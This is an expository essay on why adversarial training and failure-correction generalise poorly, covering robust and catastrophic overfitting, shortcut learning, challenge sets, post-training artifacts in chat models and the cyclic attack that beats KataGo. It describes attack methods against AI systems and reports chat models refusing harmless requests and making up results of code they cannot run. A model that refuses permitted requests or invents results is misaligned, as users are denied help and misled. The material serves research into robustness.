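Lee and colleagues explain why an attack affects hard pictures more. Suppose a network computes a score for a picture, positive when its answer is right, and turns the score into a probability with the usual S-shaped function. A training step on the picture then changes the weights roughly in proportion to one minus that probability. For an easy picture with a score of 5, that quantity is 0.007, and an attack that lowers the score by 1 raises it to 0.018. For a hard picture with a score of 0.5, the same attack raises it from 0.38 to 0.62. The increase is about twenty times as large for the hard picture, so hard pictures account for a larger share of what the network learns.

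Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 pictures and another without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first classified those 5,000 with up to 100% accuracy, and the second with 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest pictures still classified many of them correctly under attack, because it had learned what it needed from the rest.

The 0% is less surprising than it looks, because Lee and colleagues chose pictures that networks kept getting wrong. Training on only 10,000 pictures gives better evidence. Ordinary training gave 78% accuracy on test pictures whether it used the hardest 10,000 or the easiest, so the hard pictures contain patterns that carry over to new ones. Adversarial training gave 40% accuracy under attack with the easiest 10,000 but 9%, slightly worse than guessing, with the hardest. On new pictures, an attacker can undo whatever the network learned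 from the hard ones, and the network can resist attacks on the hard pictures only by memorising them.

Correct labels on these pictures made little difference to robustness, since giving the 5,000 hardest random labels left accuracy under attack on test pictures about the same. Removing the hardest 10,000 from training raised that accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.7%. The gain is small, and removing the hard pictures also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues got the best results by removing about the hardest fifth, and the gain became a loss when they removed too many. They therefore prefer to keep the hard pictures and soften their labels, so that the network is trained to be less certain the harder the picture is. Dong and colleagues had reached a related view, that some pictures naturally lie near the border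 between two categories, and that demanding full confidence on altered versions of them amounts to training on wrong labels.

Memorising unusual pictures can also make a network worse on typical ones. Xu and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-100, with and without its atypical pictures, those with high memorisation scores. Without them, a network classified 92% of typical test pictures correctly, and 52% under attack. With all of them, the figures fell to 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful pictures resemble another category, such as a plate that looks like an apple, so a network that learns to label similar pictures as plates will misclassify apples. They did not see this harm in ordinary training.

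Corrected failures resemble these hard pictures in that developers also select them because the network gets them wrong. This is a reason to expect the network to memorise them when it has to be robust around each one. However, these experiments used only photographs, and some of the hard ones are ambiguous. The grandmother prompt is hard for the model, but people don't find it ambiguous.

### Why robustness needs more examples

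Memorisation would matter less if the training set held enough information to learn the class, but for robustness it may not. In the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, where the data has $d$ dimensions, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes roughly $\sqrt d$ examples.

Let each input consist of $d=10{,}000$ numbers. Points of class +1 scatter around a centre $\theta$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and points of class −1 scatter around $-\theta$. Every number carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5:

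$$x = y\,\theta + 5z.$$

Even someone who knows $\theta$ could pick the right class only 58% of the time from a single number, but could do so very reliably from all 10,000 together.

The learner multiplies its one labelled example by the label and uses the result as its weights $\hat w$. To classify a new point, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and answers with the sign of the sum. The point's score is this sum multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The signal contributes 1 × 10,000 to the score on average. The noise in the example is unrelated to the noise in the new point, so their products largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 2,600. The average score is therefore almost four standard deviations above zero, and the classifier gets fewer than one new point in 10,000 wrong.

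Now let an attacker change each number by up to $\epsilon=0.75$. The attacker moves every number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\hat w_i|.$$

Weights copied from one example are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, but the signal in each is only 1. The attack therefore lowers the margin by about 0.75 × 41,000 ≈ 30,500, which puts almost every point on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Without the attack, the noise did little harm because it cancelled out, but the attacker can exploit every weight.

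Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, and the attack loses force.

| Examples averaged | Average score before the attack | What the attack takes off | New points misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,500 | nearly all |
| 10 | 10,000 | 11,300 | about 91% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 8,400 | about 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7,600 | almost none |

A learner who knew $\theta$ exactly would lose 7,500, so a robust classifier exists. To approach that classifier, a learner must reduce the noise in each weight, $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, to about the size of the signal, which takes a number of examples proportional to $\sigma^2$. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that limit, robustness takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$.

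A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this problem. Schmidt and colleagues drew the centre at random and asked what any procedure could learn about it from $n$ examples. An attacker with the same examples can calculate the best estimate of the centre, subtract it from each new point of class +1, and add it to each new point of class −1. If no entry of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$, the attack is allowed, and given what the examples reveal, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. Any classifier then gets half the points wrong. Only more examples help, because they make the entries of the estimate grow until the attacker can no longer cancel them. This gives a minimum of about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, up to a constant, which nearly matches the number that simple averaging needs.

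Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs, which don't follow bell-shaped distributions, when they varied the size of the training set. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, accuracy on unaltered pictures levelled off with far fewer training pictures than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all the training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures.

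Not all the examples need labels. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) describes a 2019 result that, with unlabelled data, high robust accuracy takes no more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy does. This fits the gain that Rice and colleagues got from unlabelled pictures. It also suggests that small training sets fall short mainly because they contain too little information about the inputs, which is often easier to collect than labels.

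### Why robustness may need a much larger network

A network that is too small to represent a robust rule cannot learn one, however many examples it is trained on. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares how many weights a network needs to be robust on its training points and on new points, when the classes lie further apart than the attacker can reach. The network needs at most about $N\times d$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, to be robust on $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions. To be robust on new points, it can need a number that grows exponentially with $d$, even when a hyperplane separates the two classes.

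The proof places points in a space where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, with one point at every position of a regular grid in all coordinates except the last. Each point gets a random label, and its last coordinate is set slightly above ½ if the label is +1 and slightly below if it is −1. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate exceeds ½. But any attacker can push that coordinate across ½, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and use the grid position instead. Because the labels follow no pattern, this requires storing the label of every grid position, as in a lookup table.

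With ten positions per coordinate and 20 coordinates, the table has $10^{19}$ entries. The proven minimum size of the network is smaller, because one weight can help store many entries, but it still grows as $10^{(d-1)/6}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is a number with more than 500 digits.

That bound describes the worst case. Unlike the labels on the grid, the labels of photographs are not arbitrary, and pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a smooth surface with $k$ dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$. They cite earlier work that reduced pictures of handwritten digits from 784 dimensions to about ten. The required size is manageable at ten dimensions, so the theorem does not rule out robust networks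 for real data. However, the network size needed to fit a set of points robustly still depends on how many points there are, while the size needed for a robust rule depends on how complicated the class is.

Between these two costs lies the classifier that Li and Li construct by patching an ordinary one, $f_{\text{clean}}$, around each training point. As a formula, it is

$$f(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\{\|x-x_i\|\le\delta\}.$$

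The last factor is a switch, equal to 1 when $x$ lies within the attacker's reach $\delta$ of training point $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Where a switch is on, the ordinary answer cancels and the stored label $y_i$ remains. Patches of opposite classes never overlap because the classes lie more than $2\delta$ apart. A small part of a network can calculate the distance from $x_i$, and two neurons can turn that distance into an approximate switch, so each patch needs about as many weights as the input has dimensions. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, this adds about 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. That number is large but feasible, unlike one with 500 digits.

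Li and Li also proved that, in a simplified setting, training itself produces a network that is robust only on its training examples. Each input consists of several blocks of numbers. One block holds a signal, which is the same for every member of a class, and the others hold random noise. The attacker can weaken the signal almost to nothing but cannot change the noise. A two-layer network first learns the signal well enough to classify unaltered inputs. Its learning of the signal then stalls because the attack removes almost all of the signal. Each training example has its own noise, which the attack leaves unchanged, so the network lowers its loss by linking each example's noise to that example's label.

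In a simulation, a classifier trained on 20 examples reached 100% accuracy on the training set under attack and 98.5% on new unaltered inputs, but only 17.5% on new inputs under attack. The attacker could cancel the signal completely, so no classifier could have done better than guessing on new attacked inputs. The result illustrates how training can still fit its examples when an attack removes the cause they share. It is weaker evidence about cases where enough of that cause remains to classify new inputs.

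Li and Li trained networks of four widths on CIFAR-10, a set of real pictures. From the narrowest network to the widest, accuracy under attack on the training pictures was 64%, 80%, 97% and 99.6%. As width increased, the gap between training and test accuracy stayed large at first, then narrowed gradually.

### When adversarial training lowers robustness

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training would. They trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 against an attacker who covers a 2-by-2 square of pixels with a black mask. With many training pictures, adversarial training reduced the error under attack, as expected. With few, the adversarially trained networks had a higher error under attack than networks trained without the attack.

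A linear model shows the cause. The first coordinate of each input is +6 or −6, depending on the class, and the other 999 are noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can change only the first coordinate, by up to 4.5. This is too little to flip its sign, so a classifier that used only that coordinate would make no mistakes. The learner has 50 examples and picks the separating plane that is farthest from the nearest one.

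Fifty points in 999 noisy dimensions lie far apart, so the learner can separate them quite well by their noise alone. Clarysse and colleagues showed that it combines both sources, with weights in the ratio

$$(12-2\epsilon_{\text{train}}) : 2\gamma,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the strength of the attack used in training and $\gamma$ is the distance that the noise alone provides, here about 4.5. Ordinary training gives a ratio of 12 to 9. Training against the full attack moves every example to within 1.5 of the true boundary, which makes the real clue look weak, and the ratio falls to 3 to 9. The learner now relies mostly on noise, which means nothing for a new point. By their formula, the robust error rises from roughly 2% to roughly 31%. The adversarially trained classifier is less sensitive to the attack, as intended, but it makes so many more mistakes that the change does more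 harm than good.

Clarysse and colleagues proved this only for linear classifiers with fewer examples than dimensions, and for attacks aimed at the information that identifies the class. They saw the same effect in real images when the attacker darkened the scene or blurred a moving bird. The more common attacks, which spread tiny changes over all pixels, do not usually remove that information, and adversarial training helps against them. Rewording a request to strip out every word that signals fraud is closer to an attack that does remove it. The study did not test language models, but the risk would be greatest for a company that trains on a handful of such prompts, because their incidental wording could then distinguish them from the rest of the data just as well as their purpose does.

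### How far more data narrows the gap

More data helps, as the theory predicts. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far is a 2023 recipe that adds synthetic pictures. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, produces millions of new examples for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 million for CIFAR-10. They also trained the classifier to match the generator's internal features, which further improved accuracy with and without attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

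The best network on CIFAR-10 keeps 74% accuracy under attack, according to the 2026 review *Lipschitz Thinking*. That network was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. In 2020, the best network in Rice and colleagues' first experiment reached 57%.

Further gains require far more computation and data. The scaling law behind the 74% result levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, a billion times the $10^{21}$ that the current best network needed. For networks with built-in limits, researchers can prove for individual pictures that no permitted change will alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to the share of pictures with a correct and proven answer, so each extra million pictures helps less than the one before.

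*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes part of the gap between the 90% ceiling and 100% to attacks that change a picture so much that people misjudge it too. It also notes that generating more synthetic pictures helps less when their quality is low.

The success of synthetic pictures also shows where the two-cloud model stops applying. The 2023 recipe trains its generator only on the original training set, so the millions of synthetic pictures add no information. Schmidt and colleagues' minimum training-set size holds for any learning procedure, including one that first builds a generator, so synthetic pictures could not have helped if CIFAR-10 had been too small in their sense. Plain adversarial training therefore failed to use some of the information in the training set, and some of the failures on new pictures came from how the network learned.

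## How a network learns the marks of the training failures instead of their cause

If the corrected failures share a feature, a network can learn that feature instead of memorizing each failure. The feature may be the reason the network failed, or it may be a by-product of how the developers collected the failures. Gradient descent can strengthen either one. It strengthens any feature that separates the corrected failures from the rest of the data, especially the features that lower the loss fastest. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a network learns a feature that works on the training data but not in general.

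### Ten prompts in capital letters

Suppose the company finds ten prompts that get its chat model to help with fraud. One tester wrote all ten, each as a numbered list in capital letters. The company trains the model to refuse these prompts and keep answering its usual harmless ones, none of which is a list in capitals. The model can fit this data perfectly either by refusing requests for fraud or by refusing numbered lists in capitals.

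To see which rule training produces, let the model refuse when a prompt's score is above 0, and let the score be

$$-1+w_{\text{aim}}\,a+w_{\text{format}}\,m.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the prompt requests fraud and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 3 if the prompt is a numbered list in capitals and 0 otherwise. The format has the larger value because every word of the prompt shows it, whereas the aim depends on what the words mean together. Both weights start at zero, and each training step on one of the ten prompts changes them in proportion to the features, so the format weight grows three times as fast. When the ten prompts reach the desired score of +1, the aim weight is 0.2 and the format weight is 0.6.

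| Prompt | Score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The ten trained prompts | +1 | Refused, correctly |
| A request for fraud in ordinary sentences | −0.8 | Answered, wrongly |
| A cake recipe request as a numbered list in capitals | +0.8 | Refused, wrongly |
| An ordinary harmless prompt | −1 | Answered, correctly |

Training on another thousand prompts from the same tester would not change the model, because it already gives them the right score. Testing on them would be misleading, since the model would refuse them all. Adding a single request for fraud written in ordinary sentences does help. That request and the original ten can all score +1 only if the aim weight is 2 and the format weight is 0, so continued training removes the format rule.

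The company knows about the capital letters in this example, but real collections of failures have many such marks, and developers often don't notice them until the model receives an input that lacks them.

### One kind of noise in photographs

People see a photograph covered in random specks as noisy, whatever the specks look like. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested whether networks that learn to handle one kind of noise can handle another. They trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They distorted the training pictures in various ways, including blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

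Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on some distortions lowered accuracy on others.

Training on a wider mix of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every kind of picture except those with uniform noise, and another on every kind except those with salt-and-pepper noise. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight kinds it was trained on, including the other type of noise. On the type left out, the networks scored only 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that type scored above 70%.

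The experiment does not show what the networks had learned, but they most likely adapted to the statistics of particular distortions. For example, they may have learned to discount isolated black and white pixels, which does not help when every pixel has changed slightly. People did well on distortions they had probably never seen, so a more general solution exists. These networks were small by current standards and learned from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a network with much broader training would transfer.

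### Marks left by the attack algorithm

Adversarial training can have the same problem, even though it finds new failures throughout training instead of relying on a fixed collection. All those failures come from the same search procedure, and a network can learn to resist that procedure without becoming robust.

The usual search recalculates the gradient at each of its small steps, so with $N$ steps training takes roughly $N$ times as long as ordinary training. The cheaper method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step:

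$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction initially raises the loss. This is the worst permitted change if the loss rises in a straight line over that distance, but it may not be if the loss curves.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the single-step attack and changes of up to 8/255. The network classified 85% of unaltered test pictures correctly but 0% under a multi-step attack of the same size, a failure they called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weaker attack, whereas in robust overfitting it overfits to the training pictures. In the paper's example, accuracy against the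 multi-step attack suddenly collapsed around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped, on both training and test pictures.

Early in training, before the collapse, the loss changes almost linearly around each picture, so the single step finds changes close to the worst, and the network becomes more robust to all attacks. Later, the loss curves. Suppose that for one picture it is 0.2 with no change, rises to 3 at a change of 3/255, and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. The single-step attack jumps to 8/255 and finds a loss of 0.1, so the training has nothing to correct. A multi-step attack that moves 2/255 at a time stops near the peak and fools the network. Single-step training never reaches the peak, so nothing stops the peak from growing. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the result as gradient masking, meaning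 the gradient no longer points towards changes that fool the network.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network tested with single steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, although a larger change should do more damage. The network had learned to handle changes of about the size used in training. In some cases it was more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, which suggests that the attack had become a clue to the right answer.

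Several remedies work by making the attack less predictable, which supports this explanation. When Wong and colleagues started the single step from a random permitted change instead of from the original picture, accuracy under the multi-step attack rose from 0% to 44%. Training against a seven-step attack gave 51% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Even with the random start, doubling the step size brought accuracy back to 0%. Teymourian and colleagues instead draw a random step size for each pixel, and lower the upper limit on that size when the loss starts to curve. They detect this by comparing the direction of the gradient before and after the step. In one run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy visibly dropped.

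None of this explains why the loss starts to curve. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that the cause lies in the data. They tested this by deliberately causing the collapse. To each CIFAR-10 picture they added a faint pattern that depended only on the picture's category. They used single-step training with attacks of 4/255 and 6/255, too small to cause a collapse on the original pictures. The outcome depended on the pattern's strength.

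| Strength of the added pattern | Result of single-step training |
|---|---|
| Much weaker than the attack | About as robust as on the original pictures |
| Similar to the attack | Collapse, with 0% accuracy under a multi-step attack |
| Much stronger than the attack | Robust, because the pattern alone identifies the category even under attack |

In the middle case, the pattern is enough to classify unaltered pictures but not to resist an attack, so a robust network also has to use the photograph. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked what the networks relied on by testing them on pictures with no pattern and on pictures with the wrong category's pattern. Multi-step training produced a network that used both the pattern and the photograph. Single-step training did the same until about the eighth pass, when it collapsed. Accuracy on pictures without the pattern then fell, and the network relied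 on the pattern alone, as an ordinarily trained network does.

The researchers argue that a network has to become more nonlinear to combine information from the patterns and the photographs, which makes the loss more curved. Multi-step attacks find the resulting peaks in the loss, so training limits them. Single-step attacks miss the peaks, and once the attacks stop working, training no longer rewards the harder features in the photograph. In one comparison, the loss of the collapsed network was about 100 times as curved as that of the network trained on multi-step attacks. When the researchers removed the parts of the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network did not need to combine them, the curvature stayed low and the network did not collapse.

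The added patterns are artificial, but the loss also curved sharply when a network collapsed on the original CIFAR-10. With single-step training at 8/255, removing fine detail from those pictures raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 0% to 47%. At 16/255 accuracy stayed at 0%, so fine detail cannot be the only feature involved. Wong and colleagues had suggested that networks collapse because single-step attacks cover only the corners of the permitted set. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, later work ruled this out by showing that training on multi-step attacks restricted to those corners does not lead to collapse.

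### Templates and minimal edits in text

Researchers in language processing often find a weakness in a network and then build a *challenge set*, a collection of examples that all test for it. Much of this work uses natural language inference, a task in which the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) used templates to generate hundreds of thousands of inference examples about numbers. For example, "There are 3 apples on the table" implies that there are more than 2 apples. BERT, a language model already trained on general inference examples, got 40% of these right, not much better than guessing among three answers. After training on up to 100,000 of them, it was nearly perfect on sentences from templates that it had not seen.

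This fix did not extend to the whole class. When Rozen and colleagues then trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. Accuracy on the training range was much higher. They suspect that the model mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 30 to 49, so 20,000 examples could cover each pair many times.

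The same model learned a grammatical rule more broadly. "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him", and Rozen and colleagues tested whether the model could tell such rewordings from sentences that only share most of their words. At first it almost always judged that the second sentence followed, so it got only 2% of the contradictions right. After training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90% right. The skill carried over to verbs that were not in the training examples. But when the researchers varied the complexity of the sentences, they found that training on short, simple ones worked less well on long, complex ones.

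One way to remove misleading marks is to pair each example with an almost identical one that has a different answer. Researchers ask people to flip the correct answer by changing as few words as possible, and they call the results *counterfactually augmented data*. For example, if a first sentence describes two children eating pizza, the statement "The two children are eating something" is true, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. The two statements are otherwise identical, so the network cannot separate them by length, style or topic.

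Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that the method also removes valid clues. The number of children matters too, since changing "two" to "three" would make the statement false as well. But if the editors change only verbs, each number occurs equally often with both answers. Joshi and He make this exact with a linear model. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $x_2$ be a valid feature that nobody edits, with average value $y\mu_2$ in the original data. Each edited copy keeps the same $x_2$ but has the opposite label. Over the originals and copies together, the association between the feature and the label is

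$$\mathbb{E}[x_2\,y]=\tfrac12\mu_2-\tfrac12\mu_2=0.$$

The best linear model therefore gives no weight to $x_2$ or to a misleading feature that the edits did not change. Joshi and He prove that, in their set-up, training on such partial edits gives a larger error than training on unedited data if the edited feature accounts for less than about 77% of the combined strength of the valid features.

They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 sentence pairs and an edited version of each, using one kind of edit in each run. For comparison, they trained it on a similar number of unedited examples. The table gives accuracy on new examples, grouped by the kind of edit that produced them.

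| Edit in the test examples | Trained on unedited examples | Trained on inserted words | Trained on replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| Changed quantities | 74.4% | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| Added or removed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Deleted words | 65.8% | 69.8% | 61.8% |

Each model improved on its own kind of edit and got worse on most others. A model trained on a broader kind of edit, replacing whole phrases, did better than the comparison model on three of the five kinds in the table. Training on more kinds of edit, still with 1,400 examples, also improved accuracy on MultiNLI, a more varied set of inference examples.

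The edits can also add misleading marks. People often make a statement false by inserting "not", so negative words were an even stronger sign of contradiction in the edited data than in the original data. On examples where a negative word did not mean contradiction, models trained with the edited data were 50% accurate, compared with 58% for models trained without it. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edited examples were no more useful than the same number of ordinary new ones, and that they could make models less robust on challenge sets.

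### Marks in the post-training of chat models

Developers turn a raw language model into a chat assistant through post-training, which combines many separate data sets. One may teach the model to write code, another to solve mathematics problems, and another to refuse harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that each data set also teaches incidental patterns, because its prompts share a format, vocabulary or phrasing. They looked for the source of odd behaviour in Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 have published all its training data.

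To teach its model to contradict mistaken users, Ai2 made a data set of about 11,000 prompts. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model correctly says that Watt did not. But when someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may say that Franklin did not invent it. The model had learned to disagree in response to the wording of the question, just as the capital letters had become the signal to refuse.

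Murray and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on different versions of the data. The models rejected true inventions less often when the researchers removed some of the 250 prompts, and also when they added questions about true inventions that had the same wording and proper answers. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the balancing examples did not undo the original correction.

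Other cases followed the same pattern. The training data included a few refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, presumably to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model learned to refuse a wide range of harmless questions about that phone. One set of mathematics problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its solutions used a Python library for calculations that the finished model cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 wrote code calling this library 50% more often, made up the results, and gave fewer correct answers.

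The evidence is strongest where the researchers changed the data and retrained the network. For most of the other cases, they used a tool that looks for training examples with similar answers and counts which features their prompts share. This method identifies a correlation and a plausible cause, but does not prove that the shared features caused the failure.

Commercial models show similar behaviour, but their training data is private, so nobody outside the companies can trace the behaviour to its cause. Murray and colleagues built a tool that combines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that most often lead to a chosen kind of failure. When they searched for refusals of harmless requests, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused all 75 final prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 1%. Because the tool looks for failures, these figures do not measure how often users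 meet them. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Haiku 4.5 also rejected simple, correct sums that it could evidently do. It said no all 20 times it was asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A person would see no difference between these questions, but a developer who tested only the second would have missed the failure.

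In Tülu 3, later training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, strengthened some patterns and weakened others but generally did not eliminate them. The patterns also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, which were trained on the same examples in the first stage of post-training.

### When a few examples are enough

Correcting a network on a handful of examples can teach it more than their marks. Sometimes the network could easily have learned the right behaviour, and failed only because its training data contained no examples of it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to recognise such gaps in the training data. They take a network that does well on its original task and badly on a challenge set, train it further on a small part of the challenge set, and test it on the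 rest and on the original task.

| New challenge examples | Original task | What Liu and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises close to the original level | Accuracy stays high | The original training data had a gap |
| Accuracy stays low | Accuracy stays high | This kind of network cannot easily learn the skill |
| Accuracy may rise or not | Accuracy falls | The challenge set conflicts with the original data, perhaps because of its own marks |

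Liu and colleagues further trained two language-inference networks on examples from challenge sets, which alter ordinary examples. One set adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, which leaves the meaning unchanged but had lowered accuracy considerably. Another adds "and false is not true". For one of the networks, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap on both sets, with little loss on the original task. Because 100 examples is less than 0.03% of the original training data, Liu and colleagues conclude that these failures came from gaps in that data. Further training hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of the network that could read individual letters.

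On a challenge set of sentences about numbers, one network closed the entire gap with 100 examples but became clearly worse at the original task. So few examples seemed unlikely to teach arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues examined the challenge set and found that three simple rules were enough for more than 80% accuracy. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and in 95% of those the right answer was "neither". In a reading task with a misleading sentence added to each passage, one network closed about 60% of the gap with 400 examples but also became worse at the original task. The misleading sentence always came last, so the network had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

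The drop on the original task is a useful warning, but it appears only when the learned mark also occurs in the original data and misleads the network there. "And true is true" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. A network could learn to ignore that exact phrase, score well on the rest of the challenge set and lose nothing on the original task, and the result would be classed as a gap that the examples had closed. Testing whether the network had learned anything broader would require a different meaningless addition, such as "and water is wet".

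In Rozen and colleagues' experiment with numbers, the model improved greatly on new sentences after enough training but lost up to 6.5 percentage points on the original task. Using Liu and colleagues' criteria, they interpreted this result as a gap in the original data. When they changed the range of numbers, the results pointed instead to a weakness in the model that more examples of the same kind did not repair.

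## A worked case: training Go programs against one losing pattern

The limits of a language model's failure class are often hard to define. The board game Go has a clearer example, a class of failures that amateurs can describe and easily defend against but that defeats programs that otherwise play far better than any human. Researchers have spent several years training one such program against this class and repeatedly testing the results with new attacks.

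### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses these estimates to examine possible continuations before each move. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions per move. With its December 2023 network, it is stronger than any human when it examines at least about 64 positions per move. KataGo learns almost entirely through self-play, playing against itself and training on the results.

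Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. A new attacker trained against the protected program found a different weakness.

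In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture.

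The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, an estimate that Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) revised to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo do not come from general skill at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have used the strategy against several other leading programs.

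An amateur can almost always defend against the attack by capturing the inner group before the ring is lost. The failure class can therefore be clearly defined as the positions in which KataGo loses a ring it could have saved this way. The variants differ in the size and location of the ring, the shape of the inner group and the stones around them.

### Starting practice games from cyclic positions

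In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Online players contributed other cyclic positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*.

The training worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, that attacker lost all 50 games when KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and won only 119 of 2,050 games when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the corrected networks, and it regained much of its success with a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

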